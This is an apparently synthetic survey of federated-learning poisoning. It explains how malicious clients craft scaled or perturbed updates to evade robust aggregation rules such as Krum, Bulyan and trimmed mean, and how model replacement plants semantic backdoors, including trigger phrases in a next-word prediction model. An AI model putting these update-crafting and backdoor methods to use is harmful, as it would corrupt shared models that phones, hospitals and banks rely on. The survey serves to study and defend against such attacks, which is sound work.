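# Crafting malicious updates in federated learning: backdoors, divergence and the limits of stealth

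## How a client's update changes the shared model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties, called clients, hold and do not share. Clients may be phones or organisations such as hospitals. A central server stores the shared model. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called its update, and the server combines the updates it receives. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method and its name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre.

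Google has since trained next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart reply for Android this way, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists Apple's models for Siri and the QuickType keyboard, joint training on the medical records of several hospitals, and fraud detection across banks.

The server never sees the clients' data or training, so it has to take each update largely on trust. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) says poisoning is a greater risk in federated learning than in centralised training because of this lack of visibility. The damage a malicious client can do depends on how the server turns updates into a new model and how far an update can deviate before the server rejects it.

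### One round of training

N is the total number of clients, and n is the number that take part in a given round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-silo training, where perhaps 2 to 100 organisations take part in most rounds, from cross-device training, where the server draws 50 to 5,000 devices a round from a population of millions or billions. Daly and colleagues describe a recent training run for a Japanese keyboard model that used 6,500 devices a round for 3,000 rounds over 38 days.

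A round has five steps. The server selects n clients and sends them the current model. Phones usually qualify only when they are idle, charging and on wi-fi. Each client computes an update on its own data. The server collects and aggregates the updates, dropping slow clients if enough others have answered. It then applies the aggregate to the shared model.

The two standard schemes differ in the third step. In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient, a list with one number per model parameter that gives the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction.

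In FedAvg, the client itself takes many such steps before it sends anything. Its update is the difference between the model it ends with and the model it received. A client that makes 20 passes over 600 examples in batches of 50 takes 240 steps per update. If it takes only one step, on all its data at once, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues wanted the extra local work because phones compute quickly and upload slowly.

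Whether averaging separately trained networks gives a useful model can depend on their starting parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When both had started from the same parameters, the average had a markedly lower error on the whole training set than either model alone. FedAvg depends on this common starting point, and the server sends out a new one each round.

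Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's last step in a form that covers most of the attacks in this literature:

new model = old model + (η/N) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the updates and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far one round can move the model. In FedSGD, each u is the client's gradient times a small negative number. This version gives every client equal weight. If η equals N/n, the factor in front becomes 1/n and the new model is the plain average of the clients' models. With a smaller η, the new model stays closer to the old one.

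If N = 100, n = 10 and η = 10, the server multiplies the sum of the ten clients' updates by η/N = 0.1. When all ten send +0.1 for a parameter that stands at 2.0, the sum is 1.0 and the parameter moves to 2.1. If one of them sends −5.9 instead, the sum is −5.0 and the parameter drops to 1.5. The formula doesn't limit the size of an update, so a client who knows roughly what the other nine will send can move the parameter anywhere. Robust aggregation rules are meant to address this weakness by replacing the plain sum with a calculation that limits the influence of any one client.

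### What the attacker is after

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or makes training diverge, so that the parameters never settle. Much of the literature calls clients that carry out such attacks Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may output anything.

A backdoor is a narrower change that leaves the model working normally on almost all inputs but makes it give the attacker's chosen output on certain ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish pixel-pattern backdoors, which require someone to alter the image when the model is used, from semantic backdoors, which ordinary inputs trigger. For example, a model might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, or a keyboard might complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker picked. They regard semantic backdoors as more dangerous because the attacker need not do anything after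 training. They also want the backdoor to survive later rounds, when training by honest clients may erase it.

Targeted and untargeted aims can overlap. Avent and colleagues point out that an attack that ruins the model for all but a small group of clients starts to look targeted, and that a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every test input is effectively untargeted.

Researchers score these attacks on two measures. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of backdoor test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. A backdoor needs both to be high. If the chosen output is "bird", a model that answers "bird" to every input has a perfect attack success rate, but anyone who tested it on ordinary inputs would reject it.

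Researchers usually measure an untargeted attack by how much accuracy the model loses. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, call this loss attack impact and compute it as accuracy without the attack minus accuracy under it, so a fall from 70% to 60% is an impact of 10 points. They use the best model from any point in training, which favors the defender. A run that reaches a good model and then collapses shows little impact, even though a service that kept using the latest model would lose much of its accuracy.

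### What the attacker controls and knows

In data poisoning, the client changes only its training examples, for instance by relabelling pictures of a 1 as a 7, and then trains as prescribed. In model poisoning, it manipulates the update itself or the training that produces it. Since poisoned data also ends up as an update, data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, and any defence that stopped every malicious update would stop poisoned data too. It is harder to say how much weaker data poisoning is. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal result. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's intuition is that data poisoning cannot produce arbitrary gradients, so it is not trivial to choose training examples that imitate a hand-made update.

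Data poisoning needs less access than model poisoning. An attacker can do it by influencing what a device records, without touching its software, so many more clients may be open to it. Many attacks combine the two methods. *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), puts most of the backdoor attacks it covers in a hybrid class, where the attacker prepares special training data and also alters the training or rescales the resulting update.

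Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker with nearly as much power as a client can have. Through malware on a phone, the attacker controls the local data, the training procedure and its settings, and the finished update before it leaves the device, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker cannot control the server's aggregation or the honest clients' training.

An attacker gains little from controlling a client in rounds when the server does not select it. The Japanese keyboard run had 3,000 rounds with 6,500 places each, or 19.5 million places in total. 8.5 million devices filled them, so each contributing device took part in a little over two rounds on average. Under a plain average, each device would have a weight of 1/6,500 in those rounds. A malicious hospital in a group of ten has a weight of one tenth and takes part in every round. Experiments that include f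 malicious clients among the n in every round therefore fit the hospitals much better than the phones, and what value of f is realistic became a separate dispute.

Any client that the server selects receives the current model and can inspect it. It also matters whether an attacker knows the updates that honest clients are sending in the same round and the server's aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr distinguish four attackers, who know both, only the rule, only the updates, or neither. They concede that an attacker who knows both has limited practical significance. Researchers use that case anyway because it indicates how severe an attack can be and lets a server's operator test a rule against the worst case.

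An attacker who cannot see the honest updates can estimate them. The f malicious devices also hold ordinary data, so the attacker trains on it honestly and uses the f resulting updates as a sample of the honest clients' updates. The estimate improves as f grows and worsens as clients' data differ more. An attack that works with full knowledge may be much less effective with estimates, so a reported result means little unless the reader knows whether the experimenters let the attacker see the honest updates.

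### The common form of a crafted update

Most untargeted attacks that aim to slip past a defence build their update in the same way. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write it as

malicious update = honest average + γ × p

where the honest average is the real one or the attacker's estimate, p is a chosen direction and γ, the perturbation size, sets how far to go along it. Backdoor attacks more often start from a model trained on backdoor data and multiply its update by a boost factor, β, so that it survives averaging.

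Suppose that f of the n clients send this same crafted update and the rest average to h. The plain average of all n is then

h + (f/n) × γ × p

Harm therefore grows in proportion to γ. The risk of detection grows too, because the distance between the malicious update and the honest average is γ times the length of p, and many defences discard updates that are too far from the others.

A model with two parameters illustrates the trade-off between damage and stealth. Let the honest average be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let p be the unit vector in the opposite direction, (−0.6, −0.8). Two of ten clients are malicious, and each sends (3, 4) + γp. With γ = 25 they send (−12, −16), and the overall average is (0, 0), so training stops. Any larger γ would drive the model backwards. But these updates are four times as long as the honest average and point the opposite way, so any server that inspects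 them will notice. With γ = 2 they send (1.8, 2.4), which is 2 away from the honest average and passes easily if honest updates commonly lie 3 away. The round still makes progress, by 4.6 instead of 5. This one-round calculation can't show whether many such small losses would ruin the model.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try three directions. The first is the p from the example, which is the honest average reversed and scaled to length 1. The second keeps only the sign of each parameter in the reversed average, −1 or +1. The third is the negative of the standard deviation of the honest updates, computed separately for each parameter. It shifts parameters most where the honest updates already differ most, which is where a shift is least conspicuous. Values of γ are not comparable across these directions because the vectors have different lengths. For a model with a million parameters, the sign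 vector has length 1,000, so γ = 1 produces a shift a thousand times as large as it would with a vector of length 1.

### Why inspection is hard

All this assumes that honest updates are similar enough for a malicious one to stand out. They vary more when the data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that clients draw their examples from different distributions. McMahan and colleagues built federated learning for this case, since the data on one person's phone don't represent everyone's.

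Honest clients' updates differ because their data differ, and Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens. People write the same letters with different slants. Some labels, such as kangaroos, occur only in certain places. Others look different from place to place, such as parked cars, which are covered in snow in only part of the country. The right next word after the same phrase can vary by region. Some clients also have far more data than others.

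If honest updates in the earlier example can lie as far as 10 from their average, a malicious update with γ = 10 does not stand out. The two malicious clients each send (−3, −4), which is the reverse of the honest average and has the same length. A check on length therefore does not detect them, and the round's progress falls from 5 to 3. A stricter filter would catch them, but it would also reject updates from honest people with unusual data, who may be the ones the model already serves worst.

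Shejwalkar and Houmansadr run most of their tests on IID data because attacks are hardest there. This tests an attack fairly but makes a defence look stronger than it would on non-IID data. Avent and colleagues observe that researchers who do use non-IID data have mostly made it by splitting an existing dataset by label, but real clients differ in more ways than that.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, which hides even the loose group they form. It is used because an individual update can reveal what is in a client's data. In the one-parameter example, the server would receive only the total of −5.0, which does not show whether one client sent −5.9 or all ten sent −0.5. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server can neither detect the anomalous update nor trace it to its sender.

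Some checks still work when individual updates are hidden. The server can test the new model on its own data, which should reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a backdoor whose trigger the server's operators don't know. Cryptographic proofs can show that each hidden update is shorter than a set bound, although Avent and colleagues judged that making them efficient enough was still a research problem. Researchers have also approximated one robust rule, the geometric median, by running the protocol several times, but rules that compare individual updates are generally hard to combine with a protocol designed to compute sums.

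Google has moved away from this dilemma. In its older system, phones computed gradients, and secure aggregation protected them. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, which now trains models for Google's Android keyboard, phones upload encrypted training examples instead. Training runs on servers inside trusted execution environments, hardware that hides the data from the operator and lets outsiders verify which program is running. Clients no longer send model updates that they could craft, but they still choose what data to upload, so data poisoning remains possible in principle. The paper's experiments concern device coverage, privacy and typing quality rather than attacks. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters.

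## Simple disruption and the first robust aggregation rules (2017–2018)

If a server averages the updates it receives, one malicious client can choose the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. For the plain average the proof takes two lines. Let U be the result the attacker wants, and let S be the sum of the n − 1 honest updates. The malicious client sends nU − S, and the average comes out as

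(S + nU − S) / n = U

Giving clients unequal weights, for example based on how much data they have, doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can divide by its own weight instead of multiplying by n. The server could set the malicious client's weight to zero, but it would first have to know which client is malicious.

Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter. These add up to 4.2 and average 1.05. A fifth client that wants the server's average to be −1.16 sends 5 × (−1.16) − 4.2 = −10.

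### Random noise and flipped signs

Hitting a target exactly requires knowing S, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt training does not need it. The crudest method is to send random numbers. If f clients send independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s, every parameter of the average gains noise with standard deviation s√f/n. If one client out of ten does this with s = 100, the added noise is about 10 per parameter, far more than honest values of about 1. The average still points the right way in expectation, but any single round may move the model far from where it was. Broken hardware can have the same effect, and Blanchard and colleagues had stalled processes and computation errors in mind as well as attackers.

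Sign flipping is more efficient because the malicious updates all push in the same wrong direction. The client computes an honest update h and sends −c × h for some positive number c. If the honest updates are all close to h, the average becomes

((n − f) − c × f) / n × h

With two malicious clients in ten, as in the earlier two-parameter example, c = 1 slows training and c = 4 stops it. In general, c must exceed (n − f)/f to reverse training. *Phocas* (2018), a paper about another robust rule, gives a counterexample to averaging in which one corrupted value per parameter turns the average into −g/n, where g is the true gradient. One client in five gets this result with c = 5, which moves the model a small step in the wrong direction every round.

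### Krum

The server could instead apply only the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this works against one malicious client but fails against two. The point with the smallest sum of squared distances to a set of points is their average, so one attacker can move the average far from the honest updates while the other sends that average. If two malicious clients join the four honest ones above and send −100 and −19.16, the average of all six values is −19.16, and the server picks the second attacker's update.

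A safer method is to find the n − f updates that lie closest together and ignore the rest. But with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the server would have to examine about ten billion subsets.

Their own rule, Krum, combines the two ideas. The server scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it, then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A distant update from an accomplice no longer helps the attacker, because it isn't among the near neighbours of any other update.

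With five clients and f = 1, each score covers the two nearest neighbours:

| Value sent | Two nearest values | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| −10 | 0.9, 1.0 | 118.81 + 121 = 239.81 |

The values 1.0 and 1.1 tie. Krum breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered client, so if the clients are numbered in the order shown, the server applies 1.0.

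Krum may still select a malicious update, and its proof only limits how far off that update can be. Each honest update has n − 1 others around it, of which the closest n − f − 2 count as neighbours and the remaining f + 1 do not. Since at most f clients are malicious, at least one non-neighbour is honest. Every neighbour is at least as close as that honest update, so the distances between honest updates limit how high an honest score can be. To be selected, a malicious update needs a score at least as low as the honest ones. The proof also requires n > 2f + 2, which guarantees that the selected update has at least one honest neighbour.

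It also assumes a good deal about the honest clients. Their gradients must be independent draws from the same distribution, centred on the true gradient, and they must be accurate enough to satisfy

η × (typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient) < length of the true gradient

where η² = 2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)], and the typical distance is a root mean square. For ten clients with two malicious, η is exactly 6. In the earlier two-parameter example, where the honest average had length 5, honest updates would have to lie within about 0.83 of the true gradient. Updates that commonly lie 3 away are far outside the guarantee.

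Clients can reduce the noise by using more data per gradient, but noise shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so a sixfold reduction takes 36 times as many examples. The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails however large the batches are. Blanchard and colleagues therefore claim only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small relative to the noise. They acknowledge that malicious clients can use the noise in this region to bias the server's choice. *Fall of Empires* (2019) later attacked Krum with reversed updates that stay inside the spread of honest updates. The proof also concerns single gradients, as in FedSGD, but a FedAvg update is generally not an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

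### Multi-Krum

Krum makes poor use of the honest clients because the server applies one update and discards the other n − 1. This loses the main benefit of averaging, which is that the clients' random errors partly cancel.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed repeating the selection. The server picks an update by Krum, removes it from the list, and continues until it has m updates to average. They also mentioned a faster version that computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores, but left open whether it was robust. In the example, the faster version with m = 2 averages 1.0 and 1.1 and gives 1.05, exactly the honest average. It gives the same result with m = 4.

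Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) analyse this one-pass rule under the name Multi-Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They note that practitioners have tended to prefer it to Krum because it does better in experiments, and they give what they describe as the first proof that it is robust. Their version counts one more neighbour in each score than the original and needs only n > 2f.

They measure robustness by the worst case of the ratio

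(distance from the rule's output to the honest average)² / (mean squared distance of honest updates from their average)

A lower ratio is better, and no rule can get below f/(n − 2f). For ten clients with two malicious, that lower bound is 1/3. Their formulas put Krum between 1 and 7.8, and Multi-Krum with m = n − f = 8 between 1.3 and 4.4. Multi-Krum has the better guarantee, but because the ranges overlap, the theory doesn't yet settle which rule has the better worst case at this size. Krum's disadvantage from applying a single update is clearer when attackers are rare. With one malicious client in 100, the lower bound is about 0.01, while Krum's ratio is at least 0.98.

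### Median and trimmed mean

Krum accepts or rejects whole updates. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied two rules that handle each parameter separately. Under the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it receives for a parameter and takes the middle one. Under the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it drops the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest. The resulting update under either rule may combine values from many clients and need not match any update a client sent.

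For the values −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the honest values alone | 1.05 |
| Plain mean | −1.16 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 = 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 2 or m = 4 | 1.05 |

The trimmed mean also loses the honest 1.2, which is why it comes out slightly low.

As long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. The same holds for the trimmed mean if b is at least f, because trimming then removes every malicious value outside the honest range. In this example, the fifth client cannot push either result outside the interval from 1.0 to 1.1, whatever it sends. It can move Krum's result slightly further. If it sends 0.85, the honest value 0.9 gets the lowest score, 0.0125, and the server applies an update that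 is 0.15 from the honest average instead of 0.05.

Yin and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy such protection has to cost. Let s be the number of training examples on each client. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, they bounded the error in the final model by

median: f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns) + 1/s

trimmed mean: f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns)

The f/(n√s) term is the error that malicious clients add, and 1/√(ns) is the error from limited data. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid these two terms. The median's extra 1/s term arises because the median and mean of a skewed distribution differ. It shrinks as each client averages over more examples, but it can dominate when many clients hold little data, as phones may. With 1,000 clients and 10 examples each, 1/s is 0.1 while 1/√(ns) is 0.01.

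The trimmed mean's better rate depends on a stronger assumption, that extreme gradient values are exponentially rare, while the median requires only bounded variance and skewness. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean also requires the server to choose b without knowing f. The guarantee fails if b is below f, and setting b far above f discards honest data unnecessarily.

The guarantees are weak for large models. The theorem for the median requires the share of malicious clients, plus a term of √(d × a logarithm / number of honest clients), to stay below one half, where d is the number of parameters. Even with no malicious clients, it requires more than four clients per parameter. The bound for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but it grows in proportion to d. The optimal rates also apply only to strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, unlike the losses of neural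 networks. For other smooth losses, the theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small.

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which they divided at random among the clients. The malicious clients poisoned their data by replacing each label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and then trained normally. Their updates had moderate values that would be hard to spot by size.

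| Model | Malicious clients | Mean, no attack | Mean, attack | Median, attack | Trimmed mean, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

These figures are main-task accuracy. Two malicious clients out of 40 lowered the plain mean's accuracy by 11 points, and the robust rules recovered almost all of that loss. The theorem for the median requires far more than 40 clients, so the rules can work outside the conditions covered by the proofs, at least against an attack this mild. The convolutional network lost 6.9 points under the median. Some of that loss may come from the median itself rather than the attack, but the table has no attack-free run with the median to check this.

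That drawback is easy to see when clients' data differ. Suppose only one of five clients has text containing a certain word, and the clients send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 for a parameter that matters only to this word. The mean is 1, but the median, the trimmed mean with b = 1 and Krum all give 0, so the model doesn't learn the word from this client even though every client is honest. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which introduced an attack on these rules, remarks that all the defences in this field assumed identically distributed data. If the −10 in the earlier example came from an honest hospital with unusual patients, the right answer would be −1.16, which only the plain mean gives in that comparison.

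### The √d problem

El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, argued that proving convergence was not enough, because a neural network's training can converge to many points where the gradient is small, and some of these are useless models. An attacker can therefore do damage by influencing where training converges, without preventing convergence. Rules based on an update's total distance from the others leave plenty of room for this, and the room grows with the size of the model.

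The argument depends on how differences in individual parameters add up to a distance. If honest updates vary independently in each of the d parameters with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between an honest update and the honest average is a sum of d terms of about σ² each, or about dσ². The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ², because both vary.

Now let the attacker send the honest average with a single parameter shifted by t. Its squared distance to an honest update is about

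dσ² + t²

This is less than 2dσ² whenever t < σ√d. The malicious update is then closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum selects it over them.

With a million parameters and σ = 0.1, two honest updates typically lie about 141 apart. If the attacker shifts one parameter by 90, its update lies at most about 135 from each honest one. Krum would select it, even though the shift is 900 times the normal variation in that parameter. In a model with 100 parameters, the same calculation limits the shift to 1. The shift can be much larger in the bigger model because the distance combines ordinary noise from all million parameters and doesn't show where two updates differ.

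El Mhamdi and colleagues turned this into an attack and tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The attack badly damaged models trained with Krum and with a rule based on the geometric median, a point with a small total distance to the updates.

The coordinate-wise rules stop this attack, since a value 900 standard deviations out sits at the end of the sorted list. They have the opposite weakness, because the server limits how far the attacker can shift each parameter but not how many parameters the attacker shifts at once. Small errors in a million parameters can add up to a large total. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) quantifies this weakness. The best rules can keep the total error to around σ√(f/n), where σ is now the largest standard deviation of honest gradients in any direction. The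 coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can do no better than about √d times that error in the worst case, or 1,000 times for a million parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) still uses them as simple, fast options that perform well when there are few parameters.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, which applies both kinds of check in turn. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected update each time, until it has n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected updates' values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it.

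The repeated selection removes updates that are far from the others as a whole. A malicious update with one badly shifted parameter may still get through, as the √d argument predicts, and the second step is meant to catch it. Suppose one of seven clients is malicious, the server selects five updates including the malicious one, and their values for the target parameter are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 91. The second step finds the median, 1.1, and averages the three values nearest to it, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which gives 1.1. The four honest values in the selection average 1.05, so a shift of about 90 has been reduced to an error of 0.05.

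This works because at least n − 3f of the selected updates are honest, but only n − 4f values enter the average. At least one honest value is therefore left out, and any malicious value in the average must be at least as close to the median as that one.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the attacker's remaining leeway in each of the d parameters is of order 1/√d when the total spread of the honest updates is held fixed. In the million-parameter example, the total spread is 100, and 100/√d is 0.1, the normal variation in one parameter.

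Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, about twice as many clients as the other rules:

| Rule | Clients needed | Most malicious clients among 100 | Honest clients needed against 9 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f + 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 2f + 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Multi-Krum, one pass | 2f + 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Krum | 2f + 3 | 48 | 12 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 | 24 | 30 |

The counts for the median and trimmed mean are the minimum needed to keep each parameter within the range of the honest clients' values, but the convergence theorems require more.

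"The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium" tested Bulyan with 30 honest clients and 9 malicious ones, the most it can tolerate among 39 clients. In this setting, the server selects 21 updates and then averages only 3 values for each parameter. The paper reports that training converged as if only the honest clients had taken part, though it was somewhat slower and needed larger batches.

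Computation is also an obstacle when there are many clients. Krum, and therefore Bulyan, compares every pair of updates. For the 6,500 phones in a round of the Japanese keyboard run, that would mean about 21 million comparisons of full-length updates. The server would also have to see each update individually, which secure aggregation prevents.

Even where a server can use Bulyan, an attacker can still shift each parameter by roughly as much as it normally varies among honest clients. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* does this to many parameters at once and evades both of Bulyan's steps.

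## Backdoors by model replacement (2018–2019)

Researchers designed Krum, Bulyan and the coordinate-wise rules against clients that try to make training fail, but a backdoor attack depends on training succeeding. In the attack Bagdasaryan and colleagues built, a single malicious client, selected for one round, can replace the shared model with its own. The replacement does the ordinary task about as well and also contains the backdoor.

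Data poisoning, the obvious way to plant a backdoor, barely works against averaging because the malicious client's update has a small weight and later rounds soon erase whatever remains of the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use data poisoning as their baseline and look for a way to cancel the effect of averaging.

### Deriving the replacement update

Let G be the shared model at the start of the round and X the attacker's backdoored model. The attacker, as client n, wants the server's formula to produce X:

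X = G + (η/N) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Solving for its own update gives

uₙ = (N/η) × (X − G) − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)

Like Blanchard and colleagues' calculation against the plain average, this requires the sum of the honest updates, which the attacker cannot see.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues simply drop that sum. Early in training, honest updates are large and have much in common, since every client's data call for many of the same improvements. Once the model has nearly converged, each update mostly reflects peculiarities of one client's data, and these largely cancel when the server adds them up. The sum is then close to zero, and the attacker can send

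uₙ = β × (X − G), with β = N/η

Suppose a model has one weight, with G = 0.5, X = 0.8, N = 100 and η = 1. Then β is 100, and the attacker sends 100 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 30. The server divides this by 100 and moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.8. Without the boost, the attacker would send 0.3 and the weight would move only to 0.503.

The error from ignoring the honest clients equals the distance they would have moved the model by themselves. If nine honest clients send updates that add up to 1, the weight ends at 0.81, close to the target. If each sends 2, as might happen early in training, the updates add up to 18 and the weight ends at 0.98, which leaves the server with a model that the attacker never trained or tested.

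The boost factor depends on the server's settings as well as the number of clients in the round. In this example ten clients take part but β is 100, because with η = 1 the server applies only a tenth of their average update. With η = 10 it would apply the whole average, and an update of 3 would be enough. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the factor for a server that weights clients by how much data they hold. When such a server applies the full weighted average, β is the number of examples in the round divided by the number the attacker holds. An attacker with 200 of 3,000 examples needs a factor of 15.

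The scaling factor need not be exact. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction tests, full replacement required β = 100, but smaller factors also gave a high attack success rate, and larger ones did not ruin the model's accuracy. Several malicious clients in the same round can also divide the factor among themselves. For example, five clients could each scale their update by 6 instead of one client scaling its update by 30.

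### Semantic backdoors

Replacement can install any behaviour the attacker manages to train into X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues focus on semantic backdoors, which are triggered by unaltered inputs. The trigger can be a naturally occurring feature, such as a car's colour, so that anyone's photo of such a car causes the error. It can also be something only the attacker has, such as an unusual hat or pair of glasses, which lets the attacker control when the error happens.

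They compare this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a soundly trained model. Suppose an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker doesn't control the images from the cars' cameras, so an adversarial attack would mean visibly altering hundreds of billboards. A backdoor in the shared model would affect every car that uses it, without any change to the billboards.

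By the same reasoning, they consider pixel-pattern backdoors weaker than adversarial examples, because an attacker who can alter the image when the model is used could often get the same error from an unpoisoned model.

### The image and word-prediction experiments

The image experiment used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and the server selected ten at random each round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images unevenly, so clients held different mixtures of classes. They chose three features already present in the dataset's car photographs: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a wall with vertical stripes in the background (12). The backdoored model was meant to label these cars as birds.

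Only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature. For each feature tested, the researchers kept three such images out of the attacker's training set and measured the attack success rate on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of those three. The rate therefore shows only whether the backdoor carries over to a few new photographs, which is a narrower test than using 1,000 different photographs.

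In the word-prediction experiment, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and 100 were selected each round. The users' writing differed naturally, so the data did not need to be split artificially. The attacker chose the beginning of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and a word to follow it, such as "delicious". When training the malicious model X, the attacker counted errors only on that last word, which left the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

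In the single-round test, training ran normally for five rounds, one malicious client attacked, and training then continued for 95 more rounds. The attack success rate immediately reached almost 100% on both tasks and then gradually declined. Main-task accuracy did not drop. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed to plant the backdoor.

A second test gave the attacker a fixed share of all clients and averaged the attack success rate over 100 rounds. The last two rows show the share each method needed for a similar result.

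| | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients selected per round | 10 | 100 |
| Malicious share needed, model replacement | 1% | 0.01% |
| Malicious share needed, data poisoning | 20% | 2.5% |

On CIFAR-10, one client that the server selected about every tenth round did as well as 20 clients that only poisoned their data. On Reddit, about eight clients were enough for an average attack success rate of 50%, while data poisoning needed about 2,080, or 2.5% of clients. (The paper's introduction gives 400 for data poisoning, which does not match its results.) A rate of 50% is high for this task because next-word predictors get only about 20% of ordinary words right.

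A single attack could also plant ten backdoor sentences at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time right after the attack, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that large networks have spare capacity, and that the usual quality measures assess how well a model has learned its main task but not what else it has learned.

Pixel-pattern backdoors were harder to plant because the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to train X, about 31 times as many as an honest client held. With fewer, X labelled most images as birds.

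### Why some backdoors fade

After the attack, honest clients continue training the model on data that does not reinforce the backdoor. Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Clients train the model on its main task in every round, but on the backdoor only when the server selects a malicious client.

How fast a backdoor disappears seems to depend on how much it overlaps with honest data. The backdoor for green cars faded sooner than the one for striped walls, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest clients' images. With text, backdoors faded sooner when the trigger was a common phrase, such as "like driving", or the chosen word was relatively rare, such as "Jeep". Even the backdoor that completed "like driving" with "Jeep" worked for more than 20 rounds.

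The structure of the word-prediction model also helps backdoors with unusual triggers persist. About 94% of the model's weights are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If few honest clients use the trigger words, most of the relevant weights keep the values the attacker set.

On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker's small training steps, which produce a backdoored model very close to the shared one. Most models immediately around it lack the backdoor, so the honest clients' larger steps soon remove the backdoor from the shared model. The later rise, in their account, occurs because the attack also moved the shared model in the backdoor's direction, and further training tends to reach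 another model that contains it. Larger steps by the attacker would avoid the initial drop but may produce a model that differs conspicuously from G.

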